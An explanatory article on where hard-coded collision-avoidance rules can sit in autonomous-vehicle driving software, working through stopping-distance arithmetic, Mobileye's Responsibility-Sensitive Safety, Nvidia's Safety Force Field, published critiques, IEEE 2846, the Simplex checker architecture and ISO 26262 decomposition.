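# Hard-coded collision avoidance and learned driving in autonomous vehicles

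## Where a collision rule can sit in driving software

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The software reads cameras and other sensors, works out what is around the vehicle, chooses a path, and operates the steering, accelerator and brakes. In early vehicles, engineers wrote most of the software that chose the path as explicit rules. Many developers now train this software on recorded or simulated driving, and people disagree about how many of the hand-written rules to keep, especially those for avoiding collisions.

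Some autonomous vehicles roughly match a picture many people have, in which a learned model drives and a fixed rule beneath it stops the car from hitting anything it detects, whatever the model proposes. Other vehicles don't work this way. Whether a car has such a rule, where the rule sits in the software, and what it guarantees are separate questions. The answers are not always clear-cut, even when a company claims to have such a safeguard. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a blog post by the robotaxi operator, describes a validation layer as both a "hard backstop" and "AI-based".

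### From sensors to brakes

The traditional design divides driving into four steps. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the objects and free space around the vehicle. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will go. In planning, software called the planner chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, usually covering the next few seconds. Control turns the trajectory into steering, accelerator and brake commands.

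Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead, beside a row of parked cars. Perception estimates that she is 30 m away and moving at 5 m/s. Prediction assigns some probability to her swerving around an opening door. The planner picks a trajectory that slows the car and leaves her more room, and control applies the brakes. The cycle then repeats with new sensor data. A collision rule at the planning step relies on the output of perception and prediction, so it can't protect a cyclist that perception misses.

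The division gives each module a clear job and makes faults easier to trace, but the connections between modules are a weakness. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception module can score well on detection measures that matter little for planning. The planner may also receive a delayed or simplified picture that lacks information the sensors captured, and errors accumulate from one module to the next.

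A planner can be a set of written rules or a learned policy, whose behaviour comes from training. Developers train such policies in two main ways, often one after the other.

In imitation learning, a model is trained on recordings of expert drivers until its outputs match what the experts did. This requires no explicit formula for good driving, and the model learns to handle ordinary driving competently fairly quickly. But when it strays from the expert's path, it meets situations that are rare in the recordings, so its next output is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. Dangerous events are also rare in the recordings. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) concludes that imitation provides a strong starting point for normal driving but cannot by itself enforce safety over a long stretch once conditions differ from the training data.

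Reinforcement learning lets the model drive, mostly in simulation, and scores the results. Progress might raise the score and a collision lower it, and over many attempts training shifts the model towards behaviour that scores well in the long run. In simulation, the model can crash and recover in situations that no one would stage on a public road. Xu and colleagues also note that training often takes millions of interactions, and that behaviour that works in a simulator may not carry over to the street. They add that designers have to combine safety, comfort, efficiency and legality into one number, and a model can score well without being safe in traffic. They see the method as most useful for refining a policy that already drives tolerably.

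In an end-to-end system, training covers every step from sensor input to a trajectory or to steering and braking commands, so the perception part learns to extract the information the driving part needs. Shirouzu, reporting for Reuters in July 2026, named Tesla and the London start-up Wayve as companies taking this approach, while Waymo combines end-to-end learning with coded rules and maps.

A driving system described as "end-to-end" may or may not have a collision rule. In the narrow sense, used in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, an end-to-end network takes in raw sensor data and directly outputs steering commands. Guan and colleagues regard the term as overloaded, because many systems called end-to-end keep recognisable intermediate products, such as maps of occupied space, and even safety filters. A collision rule needs at least a proposed trajectory and a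 list of obstacles to check, and a network that outputs only a steering angle provides neither. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives validation on the road as one reason for keeping explicit objects and road layout inside a largely learned model.

### The human as a safeguard

How much a collision rule has to catch depends on whether a person is monitoring the road. The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from none at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. Most of the present argument concerns Levels 2 and 4.

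At Level 2, the system continuously steers and controls speed while a human supervises. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the human's role as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 4, the vehicle drives itself within stated conditions, such as a limited service area, and needs no human driver. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer features at several levels. It also describes the role the design assigns to the person, regardless of how well they fill it, so someone who stops watching the road while using a driver-assistance feature is still the driver for SAE's purposes.

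If a Level 2 planner fails to brake for a stopped lorry, the driver is expected to brake instead. The United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems, as published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, holds drivers responsible and requires them to monitor the driving at all times. At Level 4, no driver is expected to step in, and SAE treats crash avoidance as part of the driving system from Level 3 upwards. A developer could therefore leave out a separate collision rule at Level 2 and still have the driver as an independent check, though a driver may be tired or distracted, whereas leaving it out at Level 4 would leave the learned policy with no check. A low crash rate at Level 2 also reflects the software and the driver together, so it does not show how the software would perform alone.

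### Four places for the rule

Collision avoidance can enter the software in four places, and one vehicle may use all of them.

The mildest form is a soft penalty for risky behaviour, which the planner weighs against progress and comfort. Developers can apply it during training. Waymo describes reinforcement learning in simulation, in which its driving model receives rewards or penalties for its actions. After such training, the model's parameters encode a tendency to avoid what the penalty discouraged, but the penalty itself does not run in the car.

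A soft penalty can also apply while the car is driving, when a planner scores several possible manoeuvres and chooses the one with the best balance of benefit and risk. An old Google patent, reported by the cycling news site road.cc, gave an example with a "risk magnitude" of 5,000 for being hit by a truck that was blocking the car's view, 20,000 for a head-on crash with another car and 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian. The numbers were only for demonstration. If the planner multiplies each magnitude by its probability, a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian adds a penalty of 10 points, the same as a 1 in 500 chance of being hit by the truck. A manoeuvre with a benefit of 11 points would go ahead despite either risk. Some weighing of this kind is hard to avoid, since every journey carries risk and a planner that accepted none would never drive, but it means that a large enough benefit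 can outweigh the penalty.

Under a hard constraint, the chosen trajectory may not break the limit, whatever the gain. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a planner that generates a set of candidate trajectories and applies a safety filter before scoring them. The filter makes assumptions about how other road users will behave, modifies each candidate in set ways and then runs a series of checks. The planner discards any candidate that fails a check and scores only the rest, so greater comfort cannot make up for a failed check. The protection depends on the filter's assumptions, and a trajectory that passed every check can still end in a crash if another driver does something they don't cover.

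Constraints can also be applied during training. Xu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning that includes collision avoidance as an explicit limit in the optimisation. The resulting policy may collide less often, but unless something in the car also tests each trajectory, the limit is not enforced on the road as the filter's is.

After the planner proposes a trajectory, a separate component called a checker can accept or reject it. Rejection triggers a fallback, often braking in lane. *SafetyNet* (2021) reports simulations of a learned planner with and without a checker. With the checker, collisions fell by 95% and close calls by 40%, and it also caught cases in which the planner would have run a red light or failed to give way. Passive behaviour rose by 29.5% because the car drove more conservatively. The developers ran these simulations on their own system, so the results show that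 a checker can correct a particular planner's mistakes, but not how often it would do so in real traffic.

The checker needs a fallback for when no proposed plan passes. *Mosaic* (2026) combines a learned planner with a rule-based one and verifies the proposals of both. If both fail, the car makes an emergency stop, which does not have to pass verification. This is defensible because no verified option remains, but a car that stops hard in its lane to avoid one collision may be hit by a lorry close behind.

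Automatic emergency braking (AEB), the last-moment version, is a driver-assistance function that brakes when it detects an imminent collision. The EU's legal definition, on EUR-Lex, gives its purpose as "avoiding or mitigating a collision", since braking that begins late may only soften the impact. SAE does not count AEB as driving automation, because its interventions are momentary and leave the driver's role unchanged. AEB is also by far the most common of the four. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report, 20 manufacturers had fitted it to at least 95% of their US vehicles by the end of 2023.

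AEB is a weaker assurance than it may seem. A 2024 US standard would require new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness (National Law Review, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The manufacturers' association challenged the standard in court, arguing that meeting it was practically impossible with available technology. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, citing tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026).

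### What stopping distance allows

All four arrangements meet the same physical limit. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes take effect and a constant deceleration a, needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

to stop. Take a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h, or about 34 mph), a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s². During the delay the car covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m. Braking takes another 225 ÷ 12 = 18.75 m. The total is 26.25 m. No rule can prevent a collision with something that first appears closer than that, unless the car can steer around it or the object moves away.

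A rule can still make the collision less severe. If a stationary object appears 20 m ahead, the car has 12.5 m left to brake after the delay and hits the object at about 8.7 m/s, having lost two-thirds of its kinetic energy. If the object appears within 7.5 m, the car hits it at full speed.

Speed has the largest effect on stopping distance because the formula squares it. At 30 m/s the same car needs 90 m to stop, more than three times as far. Deceleration also matters, and for a fallback it is partly a design choice. *Mosaic* sets its emergency stop to brake harder than 4.05 m/s², a threshold for comfortable braking in a widely used planning benchmark. At 4.05 m/s², the car in the example would need about 35 m to stop from its original speed.

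The calculation also shows that a last-moment rule leaves little room to stop. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, and defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s, that point comes 22.5 m away, leaving delay aside. If the software waited until then and the brakes took another half second to take effect, 15 m would remain, and the car would have to brake at 7.5 m/s² to stop in time. At the example's 6 m/s², it would hit the obstacle. A planner that starts slowing earlier does not have to rely on that margin.

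The formula also gives the maximum speed for a car based on how far it can reliably see. With the same delay and braking, a detection range of 60 m allows 24 m/s (86 km/h). The UN regulation similarly requires that the sensing system's capability determine the maximum speed at which the lane-keeping system operates. The formula needs more terms when other traffic is also moving and braking. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published model from the driving-technology company Mobileye, provides them.

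The limit is easy to misuse as an excuse, because stopping distance depends on the speed set by the driving software before anything appeared. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits a Child Near an Elementary School in Santa Monica* quotes a TechCrunch report in which Waymo said the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked hard from about 17 mph to 6 mph before contact. With the delay and braking of the example, a car needs about 8.6 m to stop from 17 mph and just under 4 m from 10 mph.

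Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon computer engineer who has long worked on autonomous vehicle safety, objects to calling such crashes unavoidable. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful driver would have slowed before the child came into view, because it was drop-off time at a school, other children were nearby, and cars were double-parked. A rule that reacts only to detected objects would not have slowed the car until the child appeared.

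## The case for a mathematical safe-distance rule

The stopping-distance formula assumes a stationary obstacle. On most roads the obstacle is another moving car, which may brake at any moment, and no software can predict with certainty what its driver will do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) doesn't require that prediction. Engineers set limits on how hard each car can brake and accelerate, and on how long the rear car takes to respond. From those limits they can calculate a gap and prove that it always leaves the rear car room to stop.

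Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) presented the model for Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argue partly from the limits of road testing. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and they expect society to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines, or one per billion hours. At an average of 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. Even over that distance, a system that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has about a 37% chance of having none, so a clean record would not distinguish it from a perfect system. They add that testing would have to start again after any change to the planning code. They think simulation doesn't remove the problem, because a simulator that matches reality for one planner may not reproduce how human drivers react to an odd manoeuvre by another.

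This is a good argument against relying on mileage alone, but it doesn't show that a proof can establish the one-in-a-billion figure. A proof about planning doesn't cover hardware failures or perception errors, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat as separate problems with their own validation methods.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that perfect safety is impossible. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, cannot stop one of them from hitting it, and the only way to avoid that position is to stay parked. The paper therefore bases its standard on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It breaks this duty into five common-sense rules: don't hit the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where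 visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The formal version has to match how people judge blame, allow normal driving, and permit a proof that a given car follows it.

### The following distance

In the simplest case two cars share one lane. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond and, at worst, is still accelerating during that moment. It then brakes, perhaps less hard than the car in front. The calculation needs six quantities:

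- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the rear car's highest acceleration during the response time
- b_min, the least braking the rear car will achieve once it responds
- b_max, the hardest braking the rule allows for in the front car

During the response time the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ. Stopping from that speed takes a further (v_r + a·ρ)² ÷ (2·b_min). The front car travels v_f² ÷ (2·b_max) before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

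d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² ÷ (2·b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2·b_max))

The result is zero when the front car is so much faster that it would stop further ahead even from no distance at all.

Comparing the two stopping points is enough only because the proof assumes that the front car may brake harder than the rear one. Once their speeds match, the front car slows more quickly, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

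Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 484 ÷ 8 = 60.5 m to stop, while the front car stops in 400 ÷ 16 = 25 m. The safe gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m, or about 2.8 seconds of travel. If b_min rises to 8 m/s², the rear car's braking distance falls to 30.25 m and the safe gap to 26.25 m, or about 1.3 seconds.

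### What the parameters decide

Changing one number cuts the required gap by more than half, and the proof holds for both values. The table shows the effects of other changes, all with both cars at 20 m/s and a = 2 m/s².

| ρ | b_min (rear car) | b_max (front car) | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 26.25 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
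| 1 s | 4 m/s² | no limit | 81.5 m |
| 1 s | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 117 m |
| 1 s | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 42 m |

The rule requires the rear car to brake at b_min or harder once it responds. Suppose a developer sets b_min at 8 m/s², but the tyres deliver only 6 m/s². The rear car keeps the calculated distance of 26.25 m. If the front car then brakes at its limit and the rear car accelerates until it responds, the rear car hits the front car at 11 m/s (40 km/h). A cautious value of 4 m/s² would have prevented this crash, but it would have more than doubled the gap on every trip, and other drivers would often pull into a gap that large.

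b_max is a guess at how hard the front car can brake, because the rear car cannot know the true limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that if the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer holds and there may be an accident. Removing the limit would mean treating every car ahead as if it were already standing still, which they say would not allow traffic to flow normally.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" concludes that regulators should set the values in the rule, because they determine what one driver may assume about another. The values could vary with the driver and the road. A robotic car usually responds faster and brakes more effectively than a person, so it could have a shorter response time (ρ) and a larger minimum braking rate (b_min), and wet or icy roads could have different values. The rule turns a vague instruction to keep a safe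 distance into a few numbers that people can debate openly, though choosing them still requires a judgement about acceptable risk.

### Sideways gaps and the proper response

The lateral rule applies the same reasoning to side collisions. The gap is safe if at least a small margin, μ, would remain after both cars drift towards each other with limited sideways acceleration during the response time, then brake sideways until their lateral speed is zero. With illustrative values of 1 s for the response time, 0.2 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for sideways braking, each car would drift 10 cm before responding and another 2.5 cm while braking. Two cars driving straight ahead would then need 25 cm plus μ between them. The margin is needed because no car holds a perfectly straight line, and without it every small wobble would trigger the rule.

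In RSS a situation is dangerous only when the lengthwise gap and the sideways gap are both too small. Two cars side by side on a motorway have no lengthwise gap but are safe while each keeps to its lane, and a car following another has no sideways gap but is safe while it stays far enough back.

The proper response, the reaction the rule requires, depends on which gap became unsafe last. If a car closes in on the one ahead in its lane, the lengthwise gap became unsafe last, so the rear car has to brake. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that it must brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again, and if it stops first, it must not set off while the gap is still unsafe. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than b_max. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, the sideways gap became unsafe last, and the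 proper response is to stop the sideways movement. For cars heading towards each other, the safe gap is the sum of their stopping distances, which is 163 m with the example's first set of values for both cars. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect harder braking from the car on the wrong side of the road.

A car in traffic works out its proper response to each of its neighbours separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works only because the rules never conflict. If they also required a front car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

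### The proof

The proof for following another car in the same lane works by induction. It shows that the car starts out safe and that each safe moment is followed by another.

Before the rear car moves, it has hit nobody, and it may set off only when the gap is safe. While the gap stays safe there is no collision, because the gap has to become unsafe before the cars can touch. If the gap does become unsafe, at the first such moment it is just large enough for the worst case, because the formula defines it that way. The rear car then makes its proper response, and either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops without touching the one ahead. A stopped car may set off again only when the gap is safe, so in both cases the same reasoning covers the next stretch of driving and every stretch after that.

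A safe-distance rule is useful because software can check it immediately. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, describes how the model reduces future safety to a condition on the current values of physical quantities. As long as the assumed limits hold, a planner needs only the present distance and speeds, not a correct prediction of the next ten seconds.

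The proof also does not depend on how the planner reaches its decisions. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that RSS treats each vehicle as a black box and imposes a contract on it. This is probably the best argument for applying the rule to a learned planner. Nobody can tell from millions of trained parameters whether a planner will drive safely, but a separate component can compare the distance between vehicles with the minimum the formula gives, and switch to the proper response when the distance is too short.

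### What is proved

The results differ in strength, and summaries of RSS often run them together.

In a single lane, a car that makes the proper response never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max or roll backwards. The guarantee requires nothing else of the front car's driver.

Under the theorem, no collisions occur on a road with several lanes if every car complies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and call the outcome "utopia". But on real roads, people tailgate, look at their phones and run red lights.

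RSS's developers also claim that a compliant car never causes an accident, which is the most important result for a company selling cars for use in ordinary traffic. This claim depends largely on how RSS defines responsibility. Under RSS, a road user is responsible for an accident if it failed to make the proper response, so a car that always makes the proper response cannot be responsible. Whether a court or a bereaved family would agree depends on how well this definition fits ordinary ideas of blame, which cannot be proved mathematically.

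The model does not prove that a compliant car will never be hit. A car waiting at a red light complies fully but can still be struck from behind. RSS does require a compliant car to compensate for some careless driving. If another car keeps drifting toward it, it must brake or swerve when doing so would avoid the crash without breaking a duty to anyone else.

A safe-distance rule can leave nobody responsible for a collision. Suppose a car is following another at a safe distance on a motorway when the front car swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle, which the following car hits. The following driver was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping its own safe distance, and the driver who swerved was not in the collision. A rule that covered this case would need a gap of about 45 m at 30 m/s, even with very strong braking of 10 m/s² and no response time. Shalev-Shwartz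 and colleagues reject such a rule because cars on motorways often drive much closer together.

RSS partly addresses Koopman's complaint about cars that slow down only after a child appears. It requires a car to drive as though someone could be in any hidden spot, moving at any speed that is reasonable for the place. The car's caution then depends on the assumed speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't suddenly cut in front of it, so it doesn't need to slow down. But they also let the speed limits in these assumptions vary with the position on the map and other conditions. A regulator could therefore require a more cautious assumption outside a school at drop-off time, though RSS itself doesn't guarantee the caution Koopman wants.

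### Nvidia's single principle

The chip company Nvidia has a rival model, described in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019). It is based on the principle that everyone on the road should carry out a safety procedure, or something at least as good, before it is too late. For a car, the procedure is to brake firmly on a set schedule while stopping any sideways movement.

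A car following this procedure may brake harder than the schedule requires, up to its physical limit. Its "claimed set" is all the places it could occupy, at each moment until it stops, if it brakes anywhere between the scheduled rate and that limit. When two claimed sets are about to overlap, each road user must do at least as much to reduce the overlap as its safety procedure would.

This produces the familiar duties for one car following another without a special rule. The rear car must brake because that shrinks the overlap, while the front car doesn't have to because its braking would make the overlap worse. With the example's speeds and braking limits, the rear car needs 50 m to stop and the front car could stop in 25 m, so the rear car must start braking when the gap is 25 m. RSS gives the same answer if the response time is zero. Nistér and colleagues leave reaction time out of the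 shared principle and expect each developer to add enough margin for its own system's delay.

Their proof works by contradiction. A claimed set never grows while its owner carries out the safety procedure. Suppose two sets came to overlap. Both road users must have started their procedures while the sets were still apart. Since neither set could grow after that, the sets could not have come to overlap. As in RSS, this holds only if everyone complies, and Nistér and colleagues say that no road user can guarantee safety regardless of what others do. Their paper is Nvidia's own account, with the full mathematics in another Nvidia document, and it cites no outside check.

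RSS and the Safety Force Field differ in how they treat dense traffic. Nistér and colleagues object to any method that measures lengthwise and sideways gaps separately and requires one of them to be acceptable. A driver joining a slow, packed lane has to edge in diagonally, and for a while neither gap is acceptable. They don't name RSS, but their description fits its definition of a dangerous situation. The Safety Force Field compares whole regions of space and time, so it can allow the manoeuvre. The same calculation works in a car park, whereas RSS needs additional definitions for places without lanes.

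The two models also handle right of way differently. RSS builds priority into its safe distances, so a car on the main road can drive normally as long as a car on the side road can still stop. Nvidia keeps priority in a separate layer so that basic collision avoidance doesn't fail when the software misreads a traffic light. As a result, a car could drive into a junction, stop there and block everyone without breaking Nvidia's collision rule. Both models require a car to brake for someone who has wrongly taken its right of way.

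### Ice, hills and unknown brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined RSS thoroughly. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, employed Weast and funded the research, but the findings were still uncomfortable for RSS's supporters.

The formula has a flaw because it compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough when the front car brakes harder. But if the rear car brakes harder, it can hit the front car while both are still moving, even when its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. The corrected version adds two distances. The gap between the cars shrinks by (v_r − v_f)·ρ + ½·(a + b_max)·ρ² during the response time, and then by u² ÷ (2·(b_min − b_max)) until their speeds match, where u is the difference in speed at the end of the response time.

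If the braking values in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4 m/s², the original formula gives a safe gap of 1.25 m. The corrected version gives 7.5 m, because the gap shrinks by 3 m during the response time, which leaves the rear car 6 m/s faster than the front car, and by another 4.5 m before the speeds match. The original proof explicitly assumed that the rear car had weaker brakes, so the theorem still holds, but a developer who used the formula where that assumption was false would have had a rule that permitted crashes. Koopman and colleagues repaired the formula by taking the larger of the two results wherever the special case applies.

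Problems caused by physical conditions are harder to fix. Braking depends on friction between the tyres and the road, which varies with the tyres, the surface and the weather. On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes. If the slope is 1 in 10 and the friction coefficient is 0.1, typical of ice, gravity cancels out the maximum braking force and the car can't slow down. Cornering also uses grip, which leaves less for braking. If the tyres can deliver 7 m/s² in total and a tight bend requires 5 m/s², only about 4.9 m/s² is left for braking.

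A difference in grip between the two cars increases the safe gap more than low grip shared by both. In the table above, the safe gap is 42 m when both cars can brake at only 2 m/s², which is less than on a good road with unequal brakes. It rises to 117 m when the rear car is limited to 2 m/s² but the front car can brake at 8 m/s². Koopman and colleagues describe how this could happen in snow, with the front car braking on a cleared track while the one behind, slightly to the side, has its wheels on ice. Knowing the average condition of the road doesn't help in this case, because braking depends on the surface under each tyre.

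The software doesn't know the true values of the quantities the rule depends on. The car in front may have better tyres or brakes than the factory fitted. The automated car's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. Sensor readings contain noise, and there is always some chance of several bad readings in a row. The rule's assumptions also fail if a boulder lands on the car ahead and stops it instantly, or if that car slides backwards down an icy hill.

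A safe-distance rule that always assumed the worst about both cars' braking would require a gap nobody would accept on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps ranging from 1.4 m to 727 m for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of half a second. The 727 m gap applies when the rear car can brake at only 0.05 g and the front car's braking has no assumed limit. With good brakes on both cars, the gap is about 40 m.

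One proposal is to divide the conditions a car may face into many small sets, called micro-operational design domains. One might be dry, flat motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a hill with patches of ice. Each set has its own limits, safe distances and proof, and engineers can test each on a track. The car switches between sets as conditions change. On a near-freezing day, it could switch to the icy set before it reaches a bridge, even if it hasn't detected any ice. A ball rolling into the road could prompt a switch to very low speed, because a child may be running after it.

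As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't remove the uncertainty about how hard the car can brake, but turns it into uncertainty about whether the car has chosen the right set. If the car mistakes black ice for wet tarmac, the proof won't apply to the road it is on. The approach is still an improvement, since it separates what engineers can prove from what the car has to estimate, and lets them test each part with suitable methods. But the car may have to try its brakes from time to time to learn how much grip it has, and the paper leaves the mathematics of switching between sets to future work.

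The critique weakens the claim that RSS is provably safe more than it weakens the case for having a rule. A learned planner also has to drive on ice, and it doesn't know how hard the car in front can brake either. Its assumptions about both are spread through its parameters, where nobody can inspect them, whereas under RSS an investigator can look up b_min and check whether the tyres could brake that hard.

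### Agreeing on the assumptions

The engineering association IEEE has standardised part of this. Its standard 2846, published in 2022, sets out a minimum list of assumptions about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave in a set of common scenarios. Developers have to consider these assumptions when they build safety models for automated driving. *Overview of P2846* (2022), a set of slides from the IEEE working group, explains that the assumptions concern the movement of pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. The stated aim is to help vehicles drive more safely without restricting them unnecessarily, the same balance that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues sought.

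The standard does not make RSS compulsory. The slides allow a combination of models, and IEEE has published a paper on how several formal models use the assumptions. The standard also does not fully settle which numbers to use. A companion document, IEEE (2024), is a recommended practice for finding suitable values for a given situation, updating them as the situation develops, and validating the choice. An amendment to the standard, which IEEE lists as 2846a, followed in 2025.

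So two companies could consider every assumption on the list and still follow the car ahead at quite different distances. That falls short of the fixed values that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set. The working group also warns on its IEEE page that following the companion practice does not guarantee that the overall system is safe.

### Mobileye's mixture of rules and learning

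In its 2017 paper, Mobileye reserves the RSS constraints for extreme cases. A separate policy, which can use reinforcement learning, does the normal driving and is supposed to drive comfortably enough that the car rarely needs the constraints.

Mobileye has kept this division while using more learning elsewhere. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes a system that combines specialised learned models with "structured logic where it matters most", and says that RSS contains safety principles the system doesn't need to learn. A later Mobileye web page, *Driving the physical AI evolution*, lists mathematical safety models alongside a learned driving policy. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that the company trains its planning in simulation and describes another division, between two layers in the car. According to the article, a fast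 layer handles immediate safety dozens of times a second, while a slower one interprets the scene and can make the car more cautious but gives no steering or braking commands. These are all the company's descriptions of its own design, and they don't show how often RSS intervenes on the road or what happens when it does.

Outside approval has so far covered how Mobileye manages safety, and has not tested the safe-distance formula or the values the company puts into it. Mobileye (2026) announced that in March 2026 TÜV SÜD, a German certification body, had recommended the company's safety management system for Level 4 vehicles.

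Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who co-wrote the RSS paper, argue in *Driving The Long Tail* (May 2026) that more data and larger models reduce errors too slowly for rare dangers. If the error rate falls with the tenth root of the amount of data, cutting it from one in a hundred to one in a million takes 10^40 times as much data. Training also aims at a low average error, so it does little to correct mistakes in very rare scenes. In their example, a car could fail every time it encountered a motorcyclist lying in the road and still have a low average error.

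This partly supports a fixed rule, because a safe-distance formula works just as well for a rare obstacle as for a common one. But the essay doesn't mention RSS. It proposes more and better-directed learning, with a software agent that finds groups of similar failures and collects or generates more examples to train on. One failure it describes is a model that overlooks people when something hides their legs or head, which no choice of ρ or b_min would make up for.

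## The case for a checker beneath a learned planner

A safe-distance formula prevents a crash only if something in the car can use it to overrule the planner. In a car with a learned planner, a checker can do this. It is a much smaller program than the planner, so engineers may be able to verify it. If the checker blocks every dangerous trajectory, the car can use an unverified planner.

### The Simplex architecture

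The idea predates learned driving on public roads. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, describes a system, known to engineers as the Simplex architecture, that switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a faster, more complicated one. They can still use the fast program. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then reads through the result once to check its order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so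 the final list is correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

Flying an aircraft is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to reject any command that might take the aircraft outside the range of states that the simple controller can handle, and to accept all others without checking that they are correct. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a secondary one based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

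Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite all the faults the engineers have allowed for. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of seminar slides on the 2001 paper, Foo stresses that reliability comes more from a simple core for the critical functions than from having two different programs. By that standard, two learned planners checking each other would not be a Simplex design, however differently they were trained.

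Sorting is easier to check than driving, though. A program can check a sorted list completely, but the safety of a trajectory depends on what other people do over the next few seconds. A checker in a car therefore needs assumptions about their behavior, such as those in RSS.

### What ISO 26262 requires

Developers who cite an established standard to support this design usually cite ISO 26262, which covers the safety of road vehicles when their electronics or software malfunction. It grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. Level D is very hard for a learned planner to meet because engineers can't specify and review its behaviour line by line.

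The standard offers a way around this, called decomposition. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes it as splitting a safety requirement into redundant ones, each of which can achieve the safety goal by itself. The separate requirements can then have lower levels. *ASIL Decomposition*, an unsigned set of online notes, lists some of the permitted splits. A level D requirement can become two at level B, and a level C requirement can become one at C and one at QM (ordinary quality management, with no safety level). Level D can also split into D and QM, which is the most attractive option for a learned planner because the checker then carries the whole safety requirement.

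The split is valid only if the two parts are sufficiently independent. Otherwise both inherit the original level, and the learned planner must again meet level D.

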